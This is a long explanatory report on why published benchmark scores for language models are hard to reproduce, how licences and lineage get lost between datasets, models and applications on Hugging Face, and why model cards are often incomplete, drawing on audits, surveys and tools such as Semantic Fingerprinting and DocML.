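Even a full evaluation recipe doesn't guarantee the same result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a benchmark collection whose makers publish the models' individual answers, and compared the scores question by question. On one test they couldn't compare anything because the same recipe had selected different questions, which they traced to a change in row order somewhere in the data-processing software. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the local run produced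 real answers with low scores. The zeros seem to reflect a fault in serving the models, but a reader who saw only the average would have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

### How often are the settings missing?

Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the result. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For ordinary tests, the study required only those two settings, and it ignored the random seed and the hardware, so many of the remaining 3.5% may also be impossible to repeat.

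Developers' own reports were the least complete. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside tester, the outside testers' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none.

These figures describe a database, though, and other people converted most of its entries from leaderboards, papers and logs. A setting that a developer mentioned deep in a technical report could easily get lost in the conversion. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That seems right for leaderboards that show only a score, but the exact 0.0% for developers is probably partly due to the conversion, much like the 0.00% for intended use in the AI bills of materials.

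Batzner and colleagues' figures, from a larger version of the same collection, depend heavily on the counting method. The software or service that ran the model is given in 2% of all entries. When each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally, the average rises to 27%, because a few huge sources with little detail no longer dominate. The equivalent average for temperature is 23%. Most results lack these settings under either method.

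A longer model card doesn't necessarily make models easier to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 cards for leading companies' models, about 476,000 words in total. It finds that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. Most of these models are closed, but someone comparing two downloaded models has the same problem.

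### How much can the chat template change a score?

The chat template is a good test of how much one missing setting matters, because researchers can switch it on and off without changing anything else. Chen and Xiao (2026) did this with a recruitment task in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 job candidates in 17 occupations and asked language models to score each résumé separately. For pairs in which they had made one candidate better qualified, they defined "validity" as the share in which that candidate got the higher score.

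They also rewrote each résumé in other styles without changing the facts, and counted how often the new style changed which candidate came out ahead. For three models they compared a plain prompt with the model's own chat template:

| Model | Validity, plain prompt | Validity, own template | Changed decisions, plain prompt | Changed decisions, own template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 | 35.7% | 29.6% |
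| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 | 36.3% | 45.6% |

The template raised validity for all three models. With a plain prompt, the two smaller models scored well below BM25, a simple keyword-matching method that scored 0.488, so an employer might have concluded that they were useless for this job. With their own templates they scored above BM25, although with only 17 occupations their lead is too small to be certain.

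Random scoring would put the stronger candidate first about half the time, so 0.287 is surprisingly low. Gemma probably gave many pairs the same score, and each tie counts as a failure. These ties may also explain why Gemma's decisions became less stable with the template. A tie that stays a tie doesn't count as a changed decision, so a model that often gives ties can look stable. Someone who read only the last two columns would think the template had made Gemma worse.

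A template can also lower a score sharply, as the R1 template did for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the maths experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues. The results differ partly because Chen and Xiao used each chat model's own template, while Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the maths model one from another model family. The tasks also differ. Ranking candidates requires only a number for each résumé, whereas a maths problem usually requires several steps of working and an answer in a form the scoring program can find. A reuser therefore can't correct for a missing template by adding or subtracting a typical amount, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model, the template and the task.

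Answer format alone can make a new method look successful. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier research that had reported higher scores from a small program that selects, for each question, which of a language model's layers to skip or run twice. Westerhoff and colleagues tested six models. Under the original setup, the program raised scores only by repairing the format of the answers. When they used a prompt that already fixed the format, the program's first choice for every model was to run the layers in their normal order, so scores did not improve.

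The wording of a prompt can change a model's score whenever the scoring program looks for the answer in a particular place. If a model solves 70 of 100 maths problems but puts only 50 of those answers where the program looks, it scores 50%. A clearer prompt could raise that to 70% without making the model any better at maths. Readers who don't know the prompt can't tell this from a real improvement.

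### When is a mismatch only noise?

Some differences between a published score and a reuser's own result are due to chance. If a card reports 70% accuracy on 200 questions, and those questions are a random sample of the kind the test is meant to cover, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points either way, so the model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be between 64% and 76%.

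A reuser who gets 66% on 200 new questions of the same kind has no reason to think the card is wrong, because both scores have a margin of error and could differ by about 9 points by chance. With 10,000 questions, the margin on a single score shrinks to 0.9 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap between LLaMA's two scores.

A reuser who reruns the same 200 questions should check which answers changed rather than rely on the 6-point margin, because any luck in the choice of questions affects both runs equally. A fall from 70% to 66% is a net loss of eight correct answers. If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, something has almost certainly changed, since chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If 28 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, randomness in the model's answers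 could easily explain the drop. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the reuser needs the original result for each question, which model cards rarely include.

Noise also makes disagreements between testers harder to count. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. They use this threshold regardless of how many questions a test has, so some of the 94 differences may be due to chance. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties, so the share depends heavily on which results count as comparable. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of pairs, so no comparison was possible for those.

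### Had the model already seen the test?

A repeatable score can still mislead if the model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. This is called test contamination, and it means the model may remember some answers without being able to solve similar problems. Preparing for contamination is one of the eight recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks.

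If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and none of them were in its training data, 80% is a fair estimate of how it will do on new questions. If 30 of them were in its training data and it got all 30 right, it got only 50 of the other 70 right, or 71%. Rerunning the test gives 80% in both cases, however carefully the author recorded the settings.

Most developers of open models don't release their training data, so readers can't search it for the test questions. Such a search would find exact copies, though it would miss some paraphrases and translations. A card that names the datasets helps somewhat, because a reader can check whether the test questions are listed, but a general collection of web pages could contain almost any published test.

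Derived models add to the uncertainty. A model fine-tuned on clean data may still be contaminated by test questions in its base model's training data. If another model generated the fine-tuning data, that model may also have been trained on the test and reproduced some of the questions. A developer can declare every dataset they used for fine-tuning and still not know whether the derived model's score is contaminated.

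Without the training data, reusers have to rely on indirect evidence of contamination. They can write new questions and see whether the model's score drops, but the new questions may just be harder. Giving both sets of questions to a second model, whose training data is public and doesn't contain the test, would help to distinguish contamination from difficulty. If the second model's score drops just as much, the new questions are probably harder. If only the first model's score drops, contamination becomes more likely, although the two models may just have different strengths. A statement from the developer about what they searched for and removed would be easier to use than these comparisons, though outsiders couldn't check it without the data.

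### Can structured records fix the problem?

One remedy is to put scores and settings in separate fields that software can read, but few model authors did this in August 2022. Jiang and colleagues counted the models on Hugging Face whose metadata included a performance claim. The share was highest, at 17%, for token classification, which labels individual words (as names or places, for example). In a large mixed category called "other", only 12 of 26,192 models (0.05%) included a claim. A summary table in the paper gives the overall share as "less than 0.1%", but that figure fits only the mixed category.

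Hugging Face has since built leaderboards on such fields. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, explains that authors add result files to their models' repositories and the site ranks the models from those files. In October 2026 VIDRAFT, a model developer, checked 1,108 entries on 44 of these leaderboards and found none marked as verified. VIDRAFT has an interest in the rankings, since its own model led 11 of them, but those 11 entries were unverified too. This suggests that hardly anyone was using the verification feature, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

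Some of the rankings also depend on very small differences. The leader on one board was ahead by 0.05 points, which would be one question in 2,000 on a test that marks each answer right or wrong. Blanco warns that some scores use the most common answer from 16 attempts, which inflates them compared with scores from a single attempt.

Batzner and colleagues' collection is a project of EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Each record covers who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means. An optional file holds the individual questions and answers, which a reuser needs for the question-by-question comparison. Reuel and colleagues' project, also from EvalEval, adds information about each benchmark and flags missing settings and conflicting scores.

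| Record | How much it covers | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Result files on Hugging Face | 1,108 entries on the 44 leaderboards in VIDRAFT's check | Whether anyone other than the author ran the test |
| Batzner and colleagues' collection | 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks | Whether a score is true, or what the missing settings were |
| Reuel and colleagues' cards | 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks | Whether the test was a good one, or whether the seed and hardware matched |

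Even the largest of these is small compared with the two million models on Hugging Face, and it is skewed towards well-known ones. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that testers evaluated most often, so someone considering an obscure fine-tuned model will probably find no results for it. The collection also accepts incomplete records, which lets it include old results, but many entries therefore lack the settings a reuser wants. A program checks each submission for required fields and correct data types, but it doesn't rerun the test. When two records conflict, as with LLaMA's MMLU scores, the collection keeps both and shows how they differ.

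The most promising way to fill these gaps is to have testing software record the settings itself, so that nobody has to remember them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops Inspect AI, a widely used program that does this. Batzner and colleagues offer an automatic converter for logs from Inspect AI and two other harnesses. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes work by the institute and the coalition on repeatable scores. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) had already listed incomplete or poor documentation of test methods, including the original code, among the main difficulties for people who maintain a public collection of tests.

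Government institutes are also working on guidance for evaluators. UK AISI describes advice from an international network of institutes on how to keep logs and track results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the same effort, ISED asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. This guidance is voluntary, and even a perfect log cannot rule out contamination, because it records what happened during the test, not what was in the training data.

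Reusers who doubt a score can rerun the test, which is often affordable for simple tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating every run in their collection of more than 200,000 results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. The estimate excludes agent tests and models that reason at length, which cost far more.

In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes what an agent test now involves. Each task is a container, a sealed software environment with a whole project inside, and the model may make hundreds of tool calls to complete it. Marking the result can require a second container and another language model as judge. Rogge ran such a test on six open models using only Hugging Face's computers and published the code, so others can copy the setup. The tasks are private, which makes them less likely to end up in training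 data but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

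## What happens to licences and lineage when metadata is missing or wrong?

Reusers can check a model's test score by rerunning the test, but no test of its weights can show whether its author had the right to publish them under a particular licence. That right depends on the datasets and earlier models used to make the model. If a model card gives the wrong licence or leaves out a dataset, the error can pass to every model and application built on it.

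### One chain from dataset to application

Suppose Ana publishes a collection of travel articles under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons share-alike licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the articles, even for profit, but they must credit Ana and release their adaptations under the same terms. Ben trains a language model on the articles and enters "MIT" as the licence in his model card. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the model, including building it into a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Cara sees "MIT" on the card and builds the model into a travel app whose code she keeps secret.

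If the share-alike condition covers trained models, Ben's label left it out. Cara followed the only licence she could see. If Ben listed the dataset in his card's metadata, she could have opened the dataset's page and noticed the conflict. If he didn't, nothing in his repository would have led her to Ana.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences. It is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence with few conditions. But of the 21 training datasets on its card, three have share-alike terms and nine have no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. The researchers call this licence laundering, because the more permissive label hides rights and duties attached to the data. They found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model. Its developers documented it better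 than most, though, and outsiders can see the conflict only because the card lists the datasets.

Software companies use programs that scan their code for conflicting licences. According to Jewitt and colleagues, none of these programs can follow a chain from a Hugging Face dataset through a model to a GitHub application, so none would have warned Cara.

### What is legally unsettled?

It is unclear whether Ben broke Ana's licence, because her condition applies to adaptations of her articles and a trained model may not count as one. A model looks more like a copy if it can reproduce long passages than if it has picked up only general patterns.

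Ben may not have needed Ana's permission. US law allows some copying without a licence as fair use, and courts have reached different results for AI training. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, the court rejected a fair use defence for a product that arguably competed with the original material. In Kadrey v. Meta, the court accepted the defence on the evidence before it. Courts in other countries apply different rules.

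Ben's own licence is uncertain too. MIT and Apache-2.0 are copyright licences. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect weights that a training program produced. In that case Ben has little to license, but Ana still has her rights in the articles.

The law is clearer about redistribution. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court treated open-source licence conditions as enforceable under copyright. In 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GPL, a copyleft licence, which requires derived software to keep the same terms. If Cara ships Ben's weights inside her app, she should therefore expect to have to meet his licence conditions, however courts rule on training.

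A false licence label can hide an expensive legal problem. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court later ruled that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

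That case was about how a developer had obtained its books. The lawsuits these researchers cite are against companies that trained models or distributed software, not people who had merely trusted a wrong label on a model. Someone like Cara is more likely to have to replace a model after its author withdraws it or changes its licence than to be sued.

### How often do licences conflict?

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, carried out the first audit of whole chains, from datasets through models to applications. They collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models in April 2025. To find applications, they searched GitHub for Python files that named one of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, then checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects, with 362,424 model-to-application links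 for which they could classify the licences of both the model and the application.

The researchers wrote a set of rules for deciding which licences are compatible. Under these rules, 128,568 of the links (35.5%) had a conflict, usually because a model with restrictions was in an application with a permissive licence. Two older sets of rules gave much lower figures on the same data:

| Step | The audit's own rules | The EU's Licensing Assistant | Rules from PeaTMOSS, an earlier study |
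|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The 35.5% conflict rate comes mostly from licences written for AI models, such as Meta's Llama licence. These restrict what people may use a model for, and the older rules don't cover them. They account for 109,214 of the conflicts with permissive applications. Without those conflicts, the rate would be about 5%.

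Probably not all 109,214 are violations. Jewitt and colleagues read these AI licences as requiring an application to include the model's terms but allowing the application's own code to have a different licence, so an MIT licence on the code isn't a breach in itself. Many Python projects also download the model from Hugging Face instead of including it, so each user gets the weights from the original page, which has the original licence. The 35.5% is a better estimate of how often someone who reads only the application's licence would miss a restriction on the model.

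The 17.5% figure for datasets and models depends less on the choice of rules, at least compared with the EU's 12.1%. Ben's mistake, putting a permissive licence on a model trained on share-alike data, was the most common conflict at this step and accounted for 37.4% of the total. Another 18.8% involved permissive licences on models trained on non-commercial data.

Many of these labels could be corrected. The researchers' program found a compatible licence for 78.0% of the dataset-to-model conflicts and 86.4% of the model-to-application ones. Ben, for example, could relabel his model CC BY-SA. But if a model carries a ban on commercial use, relabelling can't remove it, so a company that wants to sell a product has to build it on another model.

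Licences also change when people build one model from another. Laufer and colleagues found that licences within model families tend to shift from restrictive or commercial towards permissive or copyleft. Models with Llama 3 licences, for instance, tend to have descendants labelled Apache-2.0. They suggest that the preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with the original terms.

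### Where do the restrictions disappear?

"Don't Trust the Label" followed 232,270 chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A dataset's missing licence was usually hard to see from the model, because 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset had a model with a definite licence.

The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links from an unlicensed dataset to a model with a declared licence. ImageNet-1K, for example, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models that list it declare one. Clarifying the rights to a few old datasets could therefore help many people.

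Of the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Most losses happened during model training, with 23.9% of the chains losing a licence type only there, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both points. Checking only the licences of the model and the application would miss most of these losses.

Share-alike terms survived from dataset to application in only 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), while permissive terms survived in 95.1%. The figures would be similar if developers never checked the terms, so they don't show that developers remove restrictions on purpose. About nine in ten of the licences on GitHub projects in the 2025 audit were permissive. If developers choose a permissive licence out of habit, it will nearly always match a permissive dataset's terms and hardly ever match a share-alike one's.

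AI licences carried over from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI licence, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use it don't have one. Their users could easily miss the model's list of forbidden uses.

These percentages are shares of chains, so one popular model can affect them a lot. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could produce 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total. The results therefore don't mean that 37.5% of models have a licensing problem.

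The chains also include only models whose authors declared their training data. Just 7.1% of Hugging Face models had this in their metadata in August 2025 (136,890 of 1,922,385, by the permissive-washing audit's count), while 29.6% listed a base model. Datasets are listed more often for popular models. Authors who declare their data may be more careful about licences, or their licence problems may just be easier to spot. Jewitt and colleagues say they can't tell which.

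### Permissive labels without the licence

An author can choose a suitable permissive licence and still leave out what it requires. The MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD licences all require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. "Permissive-Washing" used a scanning program to look for both in chains where the dataset, model and application each had one of these three labels.

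| | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,015 datasets | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,077 models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 16,408 applications | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The difference probably has a lot to do with the two websites' conventions. Programmers on GitHub usually add a separate licence file, while authors on Hugging Face usually only enter a licence in the card's metadata. Large organisations do this too. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the licence text and a notice. The scan may have missed some files, but when checked against full scans of 364 model repositories, it had missed every licence in only 2.2% of them.

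Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving the work under ordinary copyright. That seems too pessimistic for most cases, because an author who selected "MIT" would have a hard time suing someone who relied on that choice. In practice, though, Cara can't fully comply with the licence, because she can find the standard MIT text anywhere but can't write Ben's copyright notice for him.

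Developers often leave out the notice even when the model provides one. Of 2,104 links from properly documented models to applications, only 121 (5.75%) led to an application that included the model's notice. Some of the others may not have needed it, again because the application downloads the model instead of including a copy. The program also searched for exact wording, so it would have missed rephrased notices.

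### Qwen's licence and its usage policy

A developer's own documents can also conflict. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache-2.0 and a few under MIT, but it has also published a Usage Policy that restricts how people may use them. Chae and colleagues found that neither the models' cards nor their licences mention this policy.

Suppose a company downloads a Qwen model from Hugging Face and uses it for something the policy forbids. Apache-2.0 gives the company broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model, and doesn't require it to obey a separate policy. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence doesn't allow restrictions on use. Such restrictions would also violate the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which bars licences from discriminating between fields of use.

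Even if Alibaba argued that the policy is a separate contract, it probably wouldn't bind someone who gets the model from Hugging Face, because they may never visit the page with the policy. People generally have to agree to a contract, or at least have fair notice of it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Courts in other countries could disagree. Alibaba would also have trouble finding out what people do with a model on their own computers.

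Other developers have avoided some of this confusion. Meta makes its use policy part of the Llama licence, so anyone who accepts the licence also accepts the policy. Google keeps a separate policy for its Gemma models but mentions it in their cards. For a derived model, a single licence name may not cover all the terms that apply. DeepSeek releases its distilled models under the MIT licence, but the licence terms of the models it started from also apply, so someone who reads only "MIT" may miss a restriction.

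Someone who wants to use Qwen for a purpose the policy forbids could ask Alibaba for written permission. Alibaba's reply would also settle whether it expects people who download the model to follow the policy.

### Can software fill in the missing metadata?

Licences are missing so often that some researchers have tried to infer them. Ajibode and colleagues developed Semantic Fingerprinting, which predicts missing metadata from other information in a model's repository. It works in four steps:

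1. A program takes the names of the settings in the configuration file, such as "quantization_config.bits", and ignores their values.
2. It adds the repository's tags, which are short labels such as "conversational" or "4-bit".
3. It removes settings that nearly every model has, along with any word that exactly matches an answer it is supposed to predict.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees compares what is left with models whose metadata is known, and picks the most likely answer.

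The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of five fields. This can work because changes to a model often show up in its configuration. In 99.1% of cases where a derived model gained the tag "gptq", the name of a quantization method, its configuration file also gained a setting for the number of bits.

The researchers used data from 317,133 language models on Hugging Face in January 2025. About 59% had no declared licence, and for 52.7% it was unclear how they were made, for example by fine-tuning or merging. The researchers set aside 16,579 models with complete metadata for testing. They also tried two earlier methods that copy the most common label among a model's relatives, and the table shows the better of the two results for each field.

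| Field | Semantic Fingerprinting | Copying from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Model type, such as BERT or Llama | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Reuse method | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% |

The scores for copying from relatives leave out the models for which it couldn't produce an answer, which were 7.5% or 16.6% of the test set, depending on the version. This hides a disadvantage compared with Semantic Fingerprinting, which always gives an answer, though an answer isn't necessarily better than none when there's too little evidence.

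The 83.2% score for reuse method measures agreement with keyword rules, because the "correct" answers came from searching configuration files, tags and model names for keywords such as "merged" or "4bit". If the rules mislabelled a model and the classifier learned to repeat the mistake, its answer would be counted as correct.

### How much lineage does it recover?

Ajibode and colleagues used the classifiers to fill in missing reuse methods and licences, then traced each model family from its earliest ancestor to its latest descendants. The number of chains with a known reuse method about quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's summary gives this expansion as 75.9%, but that is the share of the final chains that are new. The number of chains with a known licence slightly more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356.

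The researchers had already found the links between models in configuration files and cards, and the method only labelled them. Configuration files often name the starting model, but some give only a temporary folder on the author's computer, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x". A model with no usable record of its parent is therefore left out of the family tree, even if a program can guess its licence well.

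Merged models lose part of their history too, because the researchers recorded only the most downloaded parent of each one to keep the counts manageable. If someone merges a popular Apache-2.0 model with a little-known non-commercial one, the analysis would leave out the parent whose restriction matters.

Filling in the missing licences raised the share of incompatible patterns from 34.8% to 36.8%. A pattern is a sequence of licences, such as a non-commercial one followed by Apache-2.0, and each pattern counts once, however many families it occurs in. Conflicts are much rarer among the chains themselves. After the missing licences were filled in, about 89% of the chains had the same licence label throughout, so at most about 11% showed any change of licence, compatible or not.

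### Can anyone rely on an inferred licence?

At 74.2% accuracy, about one in four inferred licences is wrong. If a chain contains two models with inferred licences and the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.742 × 0.742, or about 55%. Ajibode and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can hide a real licence conflict or create a false one.

Accuracy is also lower for the less common licences. In an earlier round of testing, the classifier was right 78.6% of the time overall, but its average across the 11 licence categories, counted equally, was 57.3%. Apache-2.0 and MIT dominate the data, so a classifier can do well by recognising those two, but reusers most need to know about the rarer licences that forbid something. Giving rare licences more weight in training raised the average across categories to 71.3% but lowered overall accuracy to 66.9%.

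More data might improve these numbers, but a licence differs from a reuse method such as quantization, which changes the model's files. Two people could fine-tune the same model with the same settings and choose different licences. Their configuration files would be identical, so no program could tell from those files which licence each person had chosen.

Correctly predicting a missing licence wouldn't give anyone permission to use the model. If an author hasn't declared a licence, they normally keep all rights, even if a program guesses Apache-2.0 because similar authors choose it. Entering that guess in the licence field would turn an unknown licence into a definite one, which is the first kind of laundering that "Don't Trust the Label" measured.

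Inferred licences can still be useful as warnings. If the program predicts that an unlabelled model is non-commercial, a company can look for another model or write to the author, and a wrong guess wastes only some time. A wrong guess could do far more harm if the program predicts Apache-2.0 and the company ships a product on that basis. Ajibode and colleagues also suggest offering predictions to authors when they upload a model. This is a better use because the author can correct the guess and has the authority to choose the licence, at least for their own contribution.

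### Bills of materials as a record of lineage

An AI bill of materials could record the whole chain in one document. According to "Don't Trust the Label", the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already represent the datasets, models and applications in a chain, but no tool fills them in automatically from end to end. Existing generators leave many gaps, partly because they copy from incomplete model cards.

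For Cara's app, a useful bill would list Ana's dataset and its licence, the exact revision of Ben's model, and any model Ben started from. It should also record whether the author declared each entry, a program inferred it or a person checked it, so that readers can tell Ben's own statement from a classifier's guess. The bill for a merged model needs room for several parents, each with its own licence.

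A bill of materials can't correct a false statement. If Ben enters "MIT" and leaves out the dataset, an automatic generator will copy the label and leave the dataset field empty. The empty field is at least easy to see, and Jewitt and colleagues advise treating undeclared training data as a risk in itself. But a company that rejected every model with undeclared training data would rule out about 93% of the models on Hugging Face, so most companies will probably have to save detailed checks for the models in products they sell.

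## Why do authors leave cards incomplete, and what makes them write more?

Authors can leave the dataset field empty without breaking the hub's rules. Doing so saves them some time but causes problems for people who build on the model. Researchers have found several reasons for incomplete cards through surveys and interviews, but there is much less evidence about what makes authors write more.

### What do authors say stops them?

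In their 2026 survey, Ajibode and colleagues asked model authors how often each of ten obstacles had kept them from fully documenting a model. Judging by the percentages, 39 of the 50 authors answered.

| Obstacle | Always or often | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| Technical complexity of recording every detail | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 59.0% |
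| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Unsure what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% | 56.4% |
| Dataset details are proprietary | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Tools don't support documentation well enough | 12.8% | 30.8% |
| Competitors might benefit | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| Base model details are proprietary | 10.3% | 25.6% |

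With so few answers, the 64.1% for time pressure could be off by about 15 percentage points, and the small differences lower in the table mean very little.

Writing a card doesn't take long, though. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for other people's models. Each took 40 minutes on average and came to about 600 words. Most authors in the survey publish no more than five models a year, which at that rate would take them a little over three hours. Someone who uploads 2,500 models, like one of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed, would need almost 1,700 hours.

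The 40 minutes presumably covered only what the employee could find in existing sources. An author who wants to say where a model fails has to test it first, which can take days. Time pressure therefore probably explains missing evaluations and limitations better than it explains a missing licence, which takes seconds to enter.

Hugging Face's research also suggests that some sections are harder to write than others. The company questioned eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and a research intern, for *User Studies*, part of its 2022 guidebook. The participants found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write. Yet the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the sections they looked at first when reading a card. Eight people are too few to represent the site's users, but their answers fit the counts of real cards, fewer than one in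 five of which have a limitations section.

One of the eight respondents complained that good cards are "time consuming to create" and hard to keep up to date, according to Hugging Face's *Appendix* to the study. Asked what they disliked about model cards, another answered "writing them lol bless you". The study also concluded that cards turn out best when people in different roles write them. Usually only the developers know the technical details, and people who work on ethics can better judge the risks, but someone who trains models alone at home has no such colleagues.

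Large organisations have people who could help write the card but may not agree on whose job it is. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, lists three recurring documentation problems: unclear ownership, standards that differ between teams, and models that change faster than the documents can be updated.

### Unclear standards, tools and legal caution

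More than a quarter of the card authors often lacked a clear standard, even though Hugging Face offers a template and a tool that builds a card without any programming. Having too many standards may be part of the problem. Mamirov and colleagues note that developers face several overlapping formats, including model cards, datasheets for datasets, system cards and new legal requirements, each with different priorities. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests that some developers don't know about the original proposal, don't understand it or don't think it applies to them. It bases this on a comparison of cards with ethical guidelines and didn't ask developers.

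Few authors in the survey blamed their tools, but people may not miss a tool they have never used. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, data scientists who had just spent an hour documenting a model asked for better tools. Two of them said ordinary programmers were better off, because they have mature programs for generating documentation from code. Google had released a Model Card Toolkit in 2020, but Bhat and colleagues found only one project on GitHub that used it to produce a card. They suspect that it didn't help where authors needed it, because it can fill in test statistics but can't explain what a model is for or what might go wrong.

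Legal caution makes many authors hold back at least sometimes, though few run into it often. In the survey, 41% had at least sometimes held back because details of a dataset were proprietary, and a third had at least sometimes been unsure what they could safely disclose. The survey probably understates this problem for the models that matter most to reusers, because most respondents publish only a few models a year, while the developers of the big base models have lawyers and much more to lose in court.

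Authors have reason to be cautious, because disclosing details can attract complaints that staying silent would avoid. For example, the licence conflict in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 came to light through the list of datasets on its card.

### Who rewards a good card?

Cards are optional on Hugging Face, and Mamirov and colleagues add that readers have no practical way to check whether a card is complete or accurate. If readers can't tell a careful card from a careless one, authors get little credit for the extra work.

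Some employers do reward documentation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* cites several recent studies which found that companies had begun to judge some employees' performance partly on good documentation for continuous model evaluation, and that this motivated them to keep documenting. The review also reports a worry that documentation can become a box-ticking exercise. Neither finding is much evidence about unpaid authors, who have no manager to set such a target.

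The hub's encouragement seems to have had little effect by 2022, when Bhat and colleagues compared 132 documents from four sources. Fifty were cards for popular Hugging Face models, 28 were company model cards, 24 came from GitHub projects that had chosen to write a model card, and 30 were README files from GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards.

Their rubric turned Mitchell and colleagues' proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document describes unsuitable uses of the model. It records whether a document covers a topic, but not whether the information is correct or detailed. In earlier versions, raters judged quality, but they disagreed too much. Three of the yes-or-no questions still had to be reworded before the raters agreed well.

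Fewer than half of the documents covered 18 of the 22 topics. Only 32% described unsuitable uses, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the README files that never mentioned model cards, even though the site has lessons on writing model cards. The Hugging Face team wrote at least four of the 50 cards.

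The cards from companies and from GitHub volunteers covered more. People who choose to write a model card probably already care more about documentation, so these fuller cards don't show that choosing the format made them write more.

### DocML: prompts while the author works

Bhat and colleagues thought that encouragement came too late, after the author had finished the model. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, where many data scientists write and run their code. DocML lists the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code. When the author points at a section's title, it shows a short description of what belongs there, with links to good examples. When the author exports the card, it lists any empty sections. It also links sections to the code they describe, so someone who changes the training code can find the paragraph that needs updating.

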